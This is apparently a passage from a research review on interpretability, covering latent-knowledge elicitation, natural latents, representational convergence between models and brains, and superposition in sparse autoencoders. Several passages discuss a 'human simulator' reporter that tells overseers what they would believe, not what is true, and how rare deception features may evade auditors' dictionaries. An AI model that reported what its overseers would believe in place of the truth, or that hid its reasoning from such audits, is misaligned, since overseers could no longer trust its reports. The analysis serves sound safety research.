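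*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that the gap between what models know and what they report is now an empirical matter. It cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find directions in a model's activations that track truth without labelling statements as true or false. One such method, published in 2022, looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. These results support the assumption that the knowledge is there to find. They are much less useful for telling the two reporters apart, because a person with mistaken beliefs also assigns opposite values to a statement and its negation.

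The paper proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it the evaluator's quality each time, and then asking it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The model would have to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator in its training. It might extrapolate to what is true or only to what a very careful person would believe, and the training examples cannot determine which.

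### Davidson's argument

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the most extreme kind of mismatch makes no sense, where different people or periods have conceptual schemes that cannot be translated into each other. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, had written that scientists on either side of a revolution live in different worlds, and that words such as "mass" and "force" attach to nature differently before and after it. Davidson replied that Kuhn describes the older science brilliantly in modern language. He counted simultaneity in relativity among several modest differences that people can explain to each other.

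Davidson's argument against wholly alien conceptual schemes treats a scheme as a language, or as a group of languages that translate into each other. A completely different scheme would then be a language that is largely true but untranslatable. Davidson argued that we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation. He relied on a test from the logician Alfred Tarski, which requires a theory of truth to give, for every sentence, the conditions under which it is true. A theory written in English has to include the statement that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German. Davidson concluded that we could not recognise anything as true but untranslatable.

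A predictor that correctly forecasts the vault's video thousands of times is clearly tracking something, even if no one can translate its activations. A foreign speaker might not provide such evidence. Davidson could reply that people understand the video, so the system is not wholly untranslatable. That reply seems right, and it covers any system whose outputs people can use. But people and the system might have only the video in common, which is all the human simulator needs.

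Davidson's argument does not rule out partial mismatch. He accepts that one language may have simple terms with no match in another, and adds that such gaps make sense against a background of successful translation. He denies that anyone could be forced to attribute a disagreement to concepts rather than beliefs. If a friend calls a passing ketch a "yawl", he may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently, and an interpreter has to weigh the two explanations. An auditor has the same choice, but the diamond is equally at risk under either explanation.

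Davidson's account of translation is less reassuring, because he argues that interpreters must begin by assuming that a speaker is right about most things by the interpreters' own standards. Training a reporter on human judgments follows much the same policy, and the human simulator satisfies it perfectly. Davidson allows that the speaker may sometimes be wrong, but in the vault example the interpreters are wrong.

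### A strange method that people decoded

In at least one well-studied case, a network solved a familiar problem in an unfamiliar way and researchers still worked out how. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained their main network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, then after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all the others right.

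The researchers noticed that values throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the input numbers increased. From this they reconstructed the method. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, which it represents by a sine and a cosine. It combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how quickly the angle turns. It then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

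With only one value of k, some wrong answer would score 0.998, while the right one would score 1. The main network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer to 100 + 20 scores 5 and the neighbouring answer, 8, scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by changing the network. Its accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95 percent of frequencies. Replacing the network's outputs with the closest sum of the five cosines reduced the error on pairs outside the training set by about four-fifths.

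Nobody teaches children to add this way, so the study is good evidence that people can sometimes understand a strange method. But the network had only one layer and just over 200,000 weights, and the researchers could run it on every possible input and knew the right answer to every sum. The mathematics they needed was centuries old, so the network was using familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, so someone studying another network could not assume they would help. Even for this task, the result does not describe every network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts later findings that different training settings can produce different mechanisms.

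How readable a network seems can depend heavily on the mathematics used to analyze it, as networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number show. Researchers applied the same Fourier transform to these networks and found that the networks used every frequency, which suggested a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers had used the wrong transform.

Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, we can multiply 2 by 4 by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶ = 1. The paper used a transform suited to these exponents to analyse a network. Only a few frequencies then mattered, and the network turned out to convert multiplication into addition. The apparent mismatch came from how people had chosen to describe the network, and they could correct it because mathematicians already had a better description.

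### Whose categories are they?

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that present explanations of language models rest on categories supplied by the human reader. Their main example is Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another as a model answers a prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appears to go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But researchers produced this picture partly by hand, grouping many features and naming the groups, for example "say a capital". Pafla and colleagues call such categories *ontological scaffolds*. They warn of *inscription errors*, in which researchers impose an assumption on a system and then treat it as a discovery.

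Barez and colleagues raise similar concerns from within the field. They note that a label such as "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective choice, and that several accounts of a mechanism can fit the same evidence. Researchers also often study a simpler network trained to imitate the original, and the imitation may contain features that the original lacks.

The critique is right that people supply many of the categories, but those categories can still turn out to be wrong. Nanda and colleagues brought the idea of frequencies to their network, and it led to predictions that could have failed. Removing five frequencies destroyed the network's ability to add, while removing all the others left it intact. This probably would not have happened if the pattern had existed only in the researchers' description. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet passed a similar but less complete test when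 changing it made the model report bugs that did not exist.

Pafla and colleagues also argue that the things an explanation is about come into being through people's shared activity and so are not inside the model. They apply this argument mainly to everyday users of chat systems, and accept that looking inside the model can help with debugging and analysis. The argument has less force for an auditor, who wants to know what a system will do in a situation nobody has tried, because the system's internal workings affect what it does whatever the auditor calls them.

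Tests of this kind are weaker when people's own judgment supplies the answers. In the addition study, arithmetic determined the right answer for every pair of numbers, whatever the researchers believed. But to test a feature labelled "deception", researchers have to choose examples they recognise as deceptive. The feature would pass the same tests whether it tracked all deception or only deception that a person would notice, just as both reporters do in the vault.

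## The reply that capable minds converge on the same concepts

One reply to the worry about ontology mismatch is that serious mismatches will be rare, because capable learners who study the same world end up with much the same concepts. Trees, for example, grow in most parts of the world and share many properties, so any learner, human or not, that has to predict where birds nest or where shade falls does better if it treats them as one kind of thing.

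John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, developed this idea as the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which consists of three claims. The first is that systems in the world can be summarized compactly, because most of the detail inside a system has no effect far away. The second is that many different kinds of learner find and use roughly the same summaries. The third is that these summaries match the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

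The claim about compact summaries is the easiest to accept. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer can predict nearly everything that matters about it from its temperature, pressure and composition. Still, learners with different senses or tasks might find different summaries useful. And even if machines share concepts with one another, people may use different ones. The hypothesis answers the objection about alien concepts only if the machines' concepts also match human ones.

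Convergence is more plausible for some concepts than for others. The concept "tree" depends little on human psychology, but "betrayal" depends on what people expect of each other. A system that never dealt with people might have no use for "betrayal", though one that had to predict their behaviour probably would. This matters because most of the concepts an auditor cares about are more like "betrayal" than "tree".

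### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) gave part of the hypothesis a mathematical form in *Natural Latents*. They started from a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous: two theories can make exactly the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. They asked when one mind can still be certain that its concepts translate into another's.

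In their set-up, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with *latents*, which are variables that it infers but does not observe. A latent L *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent given L:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).

Someone who knows L therefore learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. A latent R is *redundant* if anyone can work it out from either part alone, which means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

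R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant in this sense, because a small patch of the bicycle's frame is enough to show it.

Their main theorem is that any mediating latent L determines any redundant latent R. Once the value of L is fixed, X₁ and X₂ vary independently, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) do too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both are R. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So R has just one possible value for each value of L, which makes it a function of L.

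Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it is both mediating and redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is close to natural. A thermometer gives the same reading in any part of the container (redundancy), and once someone knows the temperature, the details of the molecules at one end give almost no information about those at the other (mediation).

If Alice's concept is natural, then any latent Bob uses determines it as long as his latent mediates, so some function converts his concept into hers. If Bob's latent is also natural, the conversion works in both directions.

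Only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob might have no real concepts and use the raw data X₁ as his latent, which mediates trivially. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's concept must then be recoverable from X₁ alone. Bob might also have used X₂, so her concept must be recoverable from X₂ alone too. A latent that meets both conditions is redundant by definition.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

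A biased coin shows how this works when the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability b. Someone flips it 1,000 times to get X₁, then another 1,000 times to get X₂. Given b, the flips are independent, so b mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂.

The coin's bias b is also nearly redundant, meaning that either batch of 1000 flips is enough to estimate it closely. The share of heads in a batch has a standard error of √(b(1 − b)/1000), which is largest for a fair coin, at √(0.25/1000) ≈ 0.016. The two batches will therefore usually give similar estimates. Alice may think in probabilities and Bob in log odds, but the formula ln(b/(1 − b)) converts any of her values to his. Her 0.6, for example, is his ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

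Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a cruder concept, whether a batch has more heads or tails (they use the median flip). If b is 0.6, a batch will have about 600 heads, give or take 15, so both batches will almost certainly have more heads than tails. The batches are likely to disagree only when b is within about 0.03 of one half. If all values of b are equally likely at the start, someone who has seen one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for a fair flip.

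The approximate version of the theorem then limits how uncertain someone who knows the bias can be about the majority. The limit is the error in mediation, which is zero here, plus twice the error in redundancy, for a total of about 0.12 bits. A more careful calculation halves this limit. The theorem would have little practical use without this tolerance for error, since hardly any real concept meets the conditions exactly.

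### What the guarantee covers

The useful case for an auditor has a person as Alice and a machine as Bob. If "the diamond is in the room" is a natural latent, then any system that fully accounts for the connections between the relevant observations must carry that information, however strange its own concepts are. This supports Christiano and colleagues' assumption, in their work on the vault, that a correct translation exists.

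The theorem is about information, though, so a translation can exist that no one can find. If Bob stored the coin's bias in a secure cipher, his latent would still mathematically determine Alice's, but she could not read his. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They do not show how to choose the direct translator over the human simulator.

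The guarantee is also one-sided. Bob's latent may contain far more than Alice's, and unless Bob's latent is natural, Alice has no assurance that she can express the rest in her own terms. The theorem therefore applies to questions that people already know how to ask, but not to knowledge that only the machine has.

Superhuman ability is less of a problem for the theorem than it first appears, because Alice and Bob need to agree only on their predictions about X₁ and X₂. A physicist who knew only Newton's mechanics could expect a natural latent to carry over to relativity wherever Newton's predictions were accurate. It is harder to know whether a network's activations mediate between X₁ and X₂ at all. The proof doesn't apply if the network misses some of the connections between them, which can happen even when it does well on its training task.

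None of this shows that learners will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so it should suit a system that can pass along only limited information. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it should suit a system that must not depend too much on any single input. They also argue that because babies learn new words from a handful of examples, they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing the word. These are good reasons to look for convergence in real networks, where people can measure it.

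### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the paper's analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and Huh and colleagues think large networks trained on either will recover the same things behind them.

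They expect this partly because a network that must perform many tasks has fewer ways to do them all well. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to reach the best solution, if there is one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

They also prove that convergence happens in a simplified world. Suppose every photograph and every sentence records an event completely, and that one network learns to tell which photographs occur close together in time while another does the same for sentences. With enough data, the similarity that each network assigns to two events a and b approaches, up to a constant,

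log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. These frequencies don't depend on whether a camera or a writer recorded the events, so both networks end up with the same similarities. In the real world a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues give themselves.

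To measure convergence in real networks, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared on both lists. The score for two models is the average fraction of the ten that the lists shared, from 0 to 1.

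Better language models got higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would score about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also reports evidence that doesn't depend on matching pictures to captions. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks represented pictures in similar ways, while weak models varied more. The paper also maps how colours relate to each other, first from how often they appear together in photographs and then from language models trained only on text. Both methods gave roughly the layout that people perceive, which is direct evidence of a match with human concepts, though only for colour.

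### How much agreement survives closer tests

Two 2026 studies re-examined these scores, and both weakened the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures give large networks higher scores for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Wide networks score higher on these measures because they have more dimensions. Deep networks score higher because researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so having more layers makes a close match by chance more likely.

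To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and recalculated the similarity each time. They then counted only similarity above about the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall layout. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. The same contrast appeared when they replaced pictures with video, provided the video model was large enough.

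Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to which, but not on how far apart they are. This is weaker convergence than the proof implies. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes, the proof implies that distances also match across networks, and the nearest-neighbour measure does not test them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) asked in *Back into Plato's Cave* whether models agree even on neighbours once there are enough pictures to choose from. With only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour for a photograph of a car because there is no other car in the set. With millions, both can make sensible but different choices, as when a vision model finds a car in the same pose and a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

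When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest ten pictures, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model was 0.135 with a set of 1,024 pictures and 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger set, so the drop was not simply because the test was too hard. When they compared the nearest one percent of the set instead, agreement between vision and language stayed steady at every size. So the models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

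They also tested 55 language models, many newer than those in the original study. Recent models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge matched vision models less closely than the older trend predicted, and the match seemed to level off. The trend partly continued on two simpler language tests. They did not improve the vision and language models together, so they cannot rule out that better vision models would make the match closer again.

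Agreement on broad categories is still useful to interpretability researchers. This agreement lets them expect a new model to distinguish cars from birds, and it helps explain why they keep finding recognisable features. But an audit may depend on finer distinctions. What is true and what a careful person would believe are similar by almost any measure, and the human simulator reports what the person would believe even when it is false.

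It is also unclear what the models are converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the finding that models resemble each other from the claim that they have recovered an underlying reality, and finds the claim unmotivated. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement is to be expected among models trained on overlapping internet data. Models that learned from the same people's photographs and writing could share those people's habits of classification even if those habits did not reflect the structure of the world. This would help interpretability in the short run, but it would not support the natural abstraction hypothesis or give any reason to expect human concepts in systems that learn mainly from their own experience.

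AlphaZero is better evidence for the hypothesis on this point, because it never saw a human game and still formed many concepts that chess players recognise. But it was learning a board game with fixed rules that people also know completely, which may have made agreement easier.

### Comparing networks with brains

Comparing networks with brains is a more direct test of how closely networks match people than comparing networks with each other. Huh and colleagues cited the resemblance between networks and brains as evidence for their hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the prediction that, if better networks approach an ideal representation of reality that brains share, larger and more capable networks should match brains more closely.

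For a time, vision networks became more like the primate brain as they improved. Work such as *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) compared them with the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region important for recognising objects, and researchers found that better networks predicted its activity better. In the usual method, researchers record from a monkey's neurons while it looks at pictures. They then fit a formula that predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the network's activations, and test the formula on pictures they held back.

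In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues applied this method to 135 networks and recordings from two monkeys. They measured each network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph. Higher accuracy went with worse predictions of the neurons' activity. A network that was right 84.9 percent of the time predicted that activity no better than one that was right 74.3 percent of the time.

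In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that, in a public collection of results, the match with monkey neurons improved until networks reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. At that point, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. In a separate comparison of hundreds of networks, one that exceeded human accuracy in 2023 matched the neurons about as well as a small network from 2019.

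The researchers also compared networks with people. Volunteers marked the parts of each picture they thought most useful for recognising the object, and the researchers worked out which pixels most affected each network's answer. The overlap increased with accuracy at first and then dropped sharply. The most accurate networks relied more on background textures and other cues that people ignored, such as watermarks.

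The drift isn't inevitable. When Linsley and colleagues retrained six types of network to rely on the parts of pictures that people had marked, they predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the standard networks did. This suggests that the training data and goals caused most of the drift, and that developers could correct some of it. But the correction needed human labels for about 200,000 pictures, and people can't supply such labels for a subject they don't understand.

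All these results depend on how researchers measure similarity. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of measure can change which networks seem most like the brain. The monkey recordings in the 2023 study covered only 14 pictures per animal, but the public benchmark, which used other recordings, showed the same trend.

### Is this the predicted fall?

The rise and fall in these results looks a lot like Olah's curve, on which models become easier to understand up to about human level and harder after it. If the most accurate vision networks are moving away from human ways of seeing, these results would be some of the first measured evidence for the curve's downward slope.

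However, the decline comes too early to fit Olah's curve well. Of the networks that Linsley and colleagues compared with human accuracy, 30 percent performed about as well as people and only four did better. Those four cannot account for the whole decline, so much of it must have happened at or below human level. On Olah's curve, models in that range should still be getting easier to understand.

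A network can also match the brain poorly and still be easy to understand. A network that identifies an object by a watermark is not doing what a monkey does, but anyone can understand the trick once a researcher points it out. Watermarks and backgrounds are shortcuts that work on a particular collection of photographs, not superhuman concepts, and a network that relied on them would probably do worse elsewhere. The studies are therefore better evidence against steady convergence with people than for Olah's downward slope.

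### Agreement among machines, and the frontier

Huh and colleagues found that stronger vision models resemble each other more, while Linsley and colleagues found that more accurate ones resemble the visual cortex less. The groups used different models and measures, so their results may not be directly comparable. But if both trends are real, vision networks are converging on representations that people do not share. That would be compatible with the claims that compact summaries exist and that many learners find them, but it would count against the claim that people use the same summaries.

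Huh and colleagues add reasons to doubt that AI systems' present similarities with people will last. AI researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The argument for convergence also applies only to systems that must do well at many tasks. A system built to predict protein structures may find shortcuts that are useful for nothing else, and may need them to keep improving.

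The experiments also focus on subjects where agreement is most likely, mostly using photographs and captions of ordinary things for which people already have good concepts. Wentworth's claim about human concepts also concerns everyday ones. At the frontier of science, there may be natural latents that people have not found. Entropy, for example, was as useful a summary in 1500 as it is now, but nobody had the concept until the nineteenth century. If an AI system discovered another such concept, this would confirm that the world has compact summaries, but the system's auditors would still have no word for what it was thinking about.

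Convergence among machines would make auditors' work easier even if the shared concepts were unfamiliar to people. Researchers who learned such a concept from one model could reuse that knowledge when they studied the next. If systems with different training data formed the same concept, that would also be some evidence that it reflects something in the world rather than an accident of one system's training.

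Even a high rate of overlap may not be enough, because an auditor needs to understand every concept that a decision depends on. Suppose that 95 percent of a system's concepts have human counterparts, and that a plan draws on 20 of the system's concepts at random. The chance that all 20 have human counterparts is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Real plans do not draw concepts at random, so the chance would be much higher for a plan in a familiar subject and probably lower for one that depends on new science.

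## Superposition and the growing number of features

Even if every concept in an AI system were familiar, an auditor would still have to find those concepts among the system's activations. This is hard because some neurons have several unrelated meanings. The leading explanation for such neurons is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions (one for each activation) by letting the features' directions overlap. If more capable models store more features this way, reading them could be harder as well as take longer.

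### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features through a layer with fewer dimensions and then recover the list. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out the mathematics. The input x gives the strength of n features. The network computes h = Wx, which has only d numbers, where d is smaller than n, and tries to recover the input with

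x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Training penalises the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on how often they were present. When all five were always present, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

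Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.31, and non-neighbouring ones are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of about −0.81. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, measuring h along the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four readings are *interference*, meaning they come from features other than the direction's own. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negatives with zero leaves only the first feature, at 0.69. Making the directions slightly longer restores it to 1.

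The arrangement fails when the first and third features are present together. The readout is then 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for each of them and 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 for the second feature, which is absent. After the same subtraction, only the absent feature remains in the network's output.

Packing therefore works only if features are *sparse*, meaning each is usually absent. If each of the five is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more will be present in 81 percent of inputs. If each is present 10 percent of the time, that falls to 8 percent, and at 1 percent, to 0.1 percent.

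Zhao concludes that frequent and important features tend to get their own directions, while rare or unimportant ones can share directions with less harm to the model's performance. "Important" here means useful for the training task. A feature that matters greatly to an auditor, such as one active only when the model is about to deceive someone, could be rare and contribute little to that task, which would make it a likely candidate for superposition.

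### How many directions fit

Two dimensions make the overlaps severe. In a wide layer, random directions are almost perpendicular. The cosine between two of them averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096. The chance that it falls outside the range from −e to e is at most about 2 exp(−e²d/2). Since N directions form about N²/2 pairs, we can expect fewer than one pair outside the range as long as N is below

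exp(e²d/4).

For e = 0.1, this is about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 6 × 10¹⁷ in 16,384 dimensions. Quadrupling the layer's width raises the number of directions to the fourth power.

This calculation shows how many directions fit, but not that any network uses them. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several things even when a layer has enough neurons for every feature, and the usual extraction methods can find recognisable features where there is no superposition.

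Storing many features in a layer does not guarantee that anyone can recover them, because small overlaps between their directions add up when many features are present together. If k other features are present at strength 1 in random directions in a d-dimensional space, the interference along any one direction has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). For 300 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.27, so about 3 percent of absent features will give a reading above 0.5. A layer that stores a million features would then give about 32,000 false readings alongside 300 real features.

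A better method looks for the smallest set of features that accounts for the whole activation. This provably works when few enough features are active at once and their directions overlap little enough. If the largest overlap is 0.1, the standard guarantee covers at most five active features, though this is a worst-case limit and such methods often succeed well beyond it. The guarantee also assumes that the directions are already known, but researchers studying a language model have to learn them from the activations.

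### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction Wᵢ and adds the results to a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢWᵢ.

Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders to minimise the average of

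‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖Wᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the features used, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Including the length ‖Wᵢ‖ stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

In the earlier example, the layer has activations of 3 and 4 and a bridge feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder that has learned this direction can reconstruct the activations with one feature at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. An autoencoder that uses the two neurons as its features needs strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the bridge feature only because its penalty is lower.

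The sparsity penalty also makes the estimated feature strengths too low. With λ = 1, the best strength for the bridge feature is the value of f that minimises (5 − f)² + f, which is 4.5 rather than 5. Some later designs avoid this shrinkage by removing the penalty and allowing only a fixed number of features per input.

Minimising this loss does not guarantee that the autoencoder finds the features the model uses. Zhao notes, for example, that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training data.

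### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2024, researchers applied the method to two commercial models. Templeton and colleagues made three dictionaries of features for Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Features in dictionary | Dead | Live features |
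|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1.03 million |
| 4.19 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

A dictionary 32 times as large had only about 11 times as many live features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

The largest dictionary also lacked concepts that the model clearly had. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. The missing concepts tended to be rare in the training data. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept whose frequency was above roughly one divided by the number of live features. If this pattern continues, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens will take about a billion live features.

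The computation needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Finding a concept that is ten times rarer requires a dictionary with ten times as many features, and about ten times as much training text to include the same number of examples. It therefore requires roughly 100 times the computation.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). When they replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The reconstructions therefore lost much of what GPT-4 had gained from the rest of its training, which may include the abilities an auditor would most want to examine.

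Both models are now several generations old. Barez and colleagues say the main public dictionaries for models with more than 10 billion weights are those for Google's open Gemma models.

### Known failures

Part of every activation remains unexplained, and that part may affect the model's behavior. A related tool, the *cross-layer transcoder*, uses features from one layer to reconstruct computations in that layer and all later ones. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced the corresponding parts of an 18-layer language model with these reconstructions, the model's first choice for the next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts.

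The features a dictionary does contain can also be misleading. In *feature splitting*, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. The split may usefully separate river banks from investment banks, or it may produce several detectors for the word "bank" that add little to a researcher's understanding. There may be no single correct number of features to find.

*Feature absorption* is more troubling for an auditor. Suppose one feature represents words that start with S and another represents the word "short". The autoencoder is penalized for activating features, so when "short" appears, it can reduce the penalty by including the S direction in the "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive. The general feature then looks like a reliable detector of words that start with S but misses "short". A feature labelled "deception" could miss some cases of deception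 in the same way, and an auditor might not find them by looking at the cases where the feature was active.

Dictionaries also vary from run to run. Two autoencoders trained on the same data, with only the random starting values changed, often share fewer than half of their features. Common, clear features tend to reappear, but rare ones vary much more, which is a serious weakness for audits that depend on finding one rare feature. Broad groups of related features may be more stable than the individual features.

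In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. Simple probes on the original activations did this almost perfectly. Detectors built from autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, even when they had done well on the familiar ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team made fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not call the method useless.

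This result counts against using autoencoders to look for a known property when labelled examples are available. Barez and colleagues cite other comparisons in which probes detected concepts better than autoencoders did. But the main reason to build a dictionary is to find properties nobody has thought to probe for, and DeepMind's test did not measure how well autoencoders do this.

### Does packing get worse with capability?

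A more capable model presumably has more features, but a larger one also has more dimensions. The number of weights in a transformer grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, so a model four times as wide and four times as deep has about 64 times as many weights. If its features grow in proportion to its weights, it has about 16 times as many features per dimension.

Interference depends on how many features are present at once rather than on how many the model stores, so a growing number of stored features does not necessarily make superposition worse. In the earlier example, a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million stored features gave about 32,000 false readings. Suppose the layer widens to 16,384 dimensions and stores 64 million features, still with 300 present at a time. The standard deviation of the interference falls from 0.27 to 0.14, and false readings fall to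 about 7,000. If the number present also quadruples, to 1,200, the standard deviation stays at 0.27 and false readings rise to about 2 million.

The answer depends heavily on how many features a model uses at once. Researchers cannot read that number directly from an autoencoder, because the number of active features it finds depends partly on the sparsity penalty λ or on a limit the researchers set.

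One theory connects superposition to *scaling laws*, formulas for how a model's error falls as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore argue that much of a language model's error comes from overlapping directions. In a model of width d, the average squared cosine between random directions is 1/d, so this part of the error should halve when the width doubles. Toy networks with strong superposition behaved this way, and several families of open language models came close.

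The theory supports part of the objection, because it implies that language models of every size examined are heavily packed with features. But it also implies that larger models predict better partly because their features interfere less. The evidence for the theory is indirect, since other theories produce similar scaling laws. Zhao describes one that does not require superposition, in which extra data and computation let a model learn progressively less important patterns. Zhao considers it an open question whether larger models become easier to interpret, because their features specialise, or harder, because their circuits spread out.

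The argument that superposition will worsen is strongest when a model becomes more capable without getting wider. Better training data could teach it more concepts while its number of dimensions stays the same. If it also used more of those concepts at once, interference would increase.

### A packed feature may be familiar

Superposition makes features hard to separate without making them alien. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet may share its dimensions with thousands of others, yet anyone can understand it once researchers have isolated it. A superhuman concept could be easy to isolate, because its direction doesn't overlap with those of other features, and still be hard to understand. Superposition therefore supports the claim that the reading task grows with capability, but not the claim about ontology mismatch.

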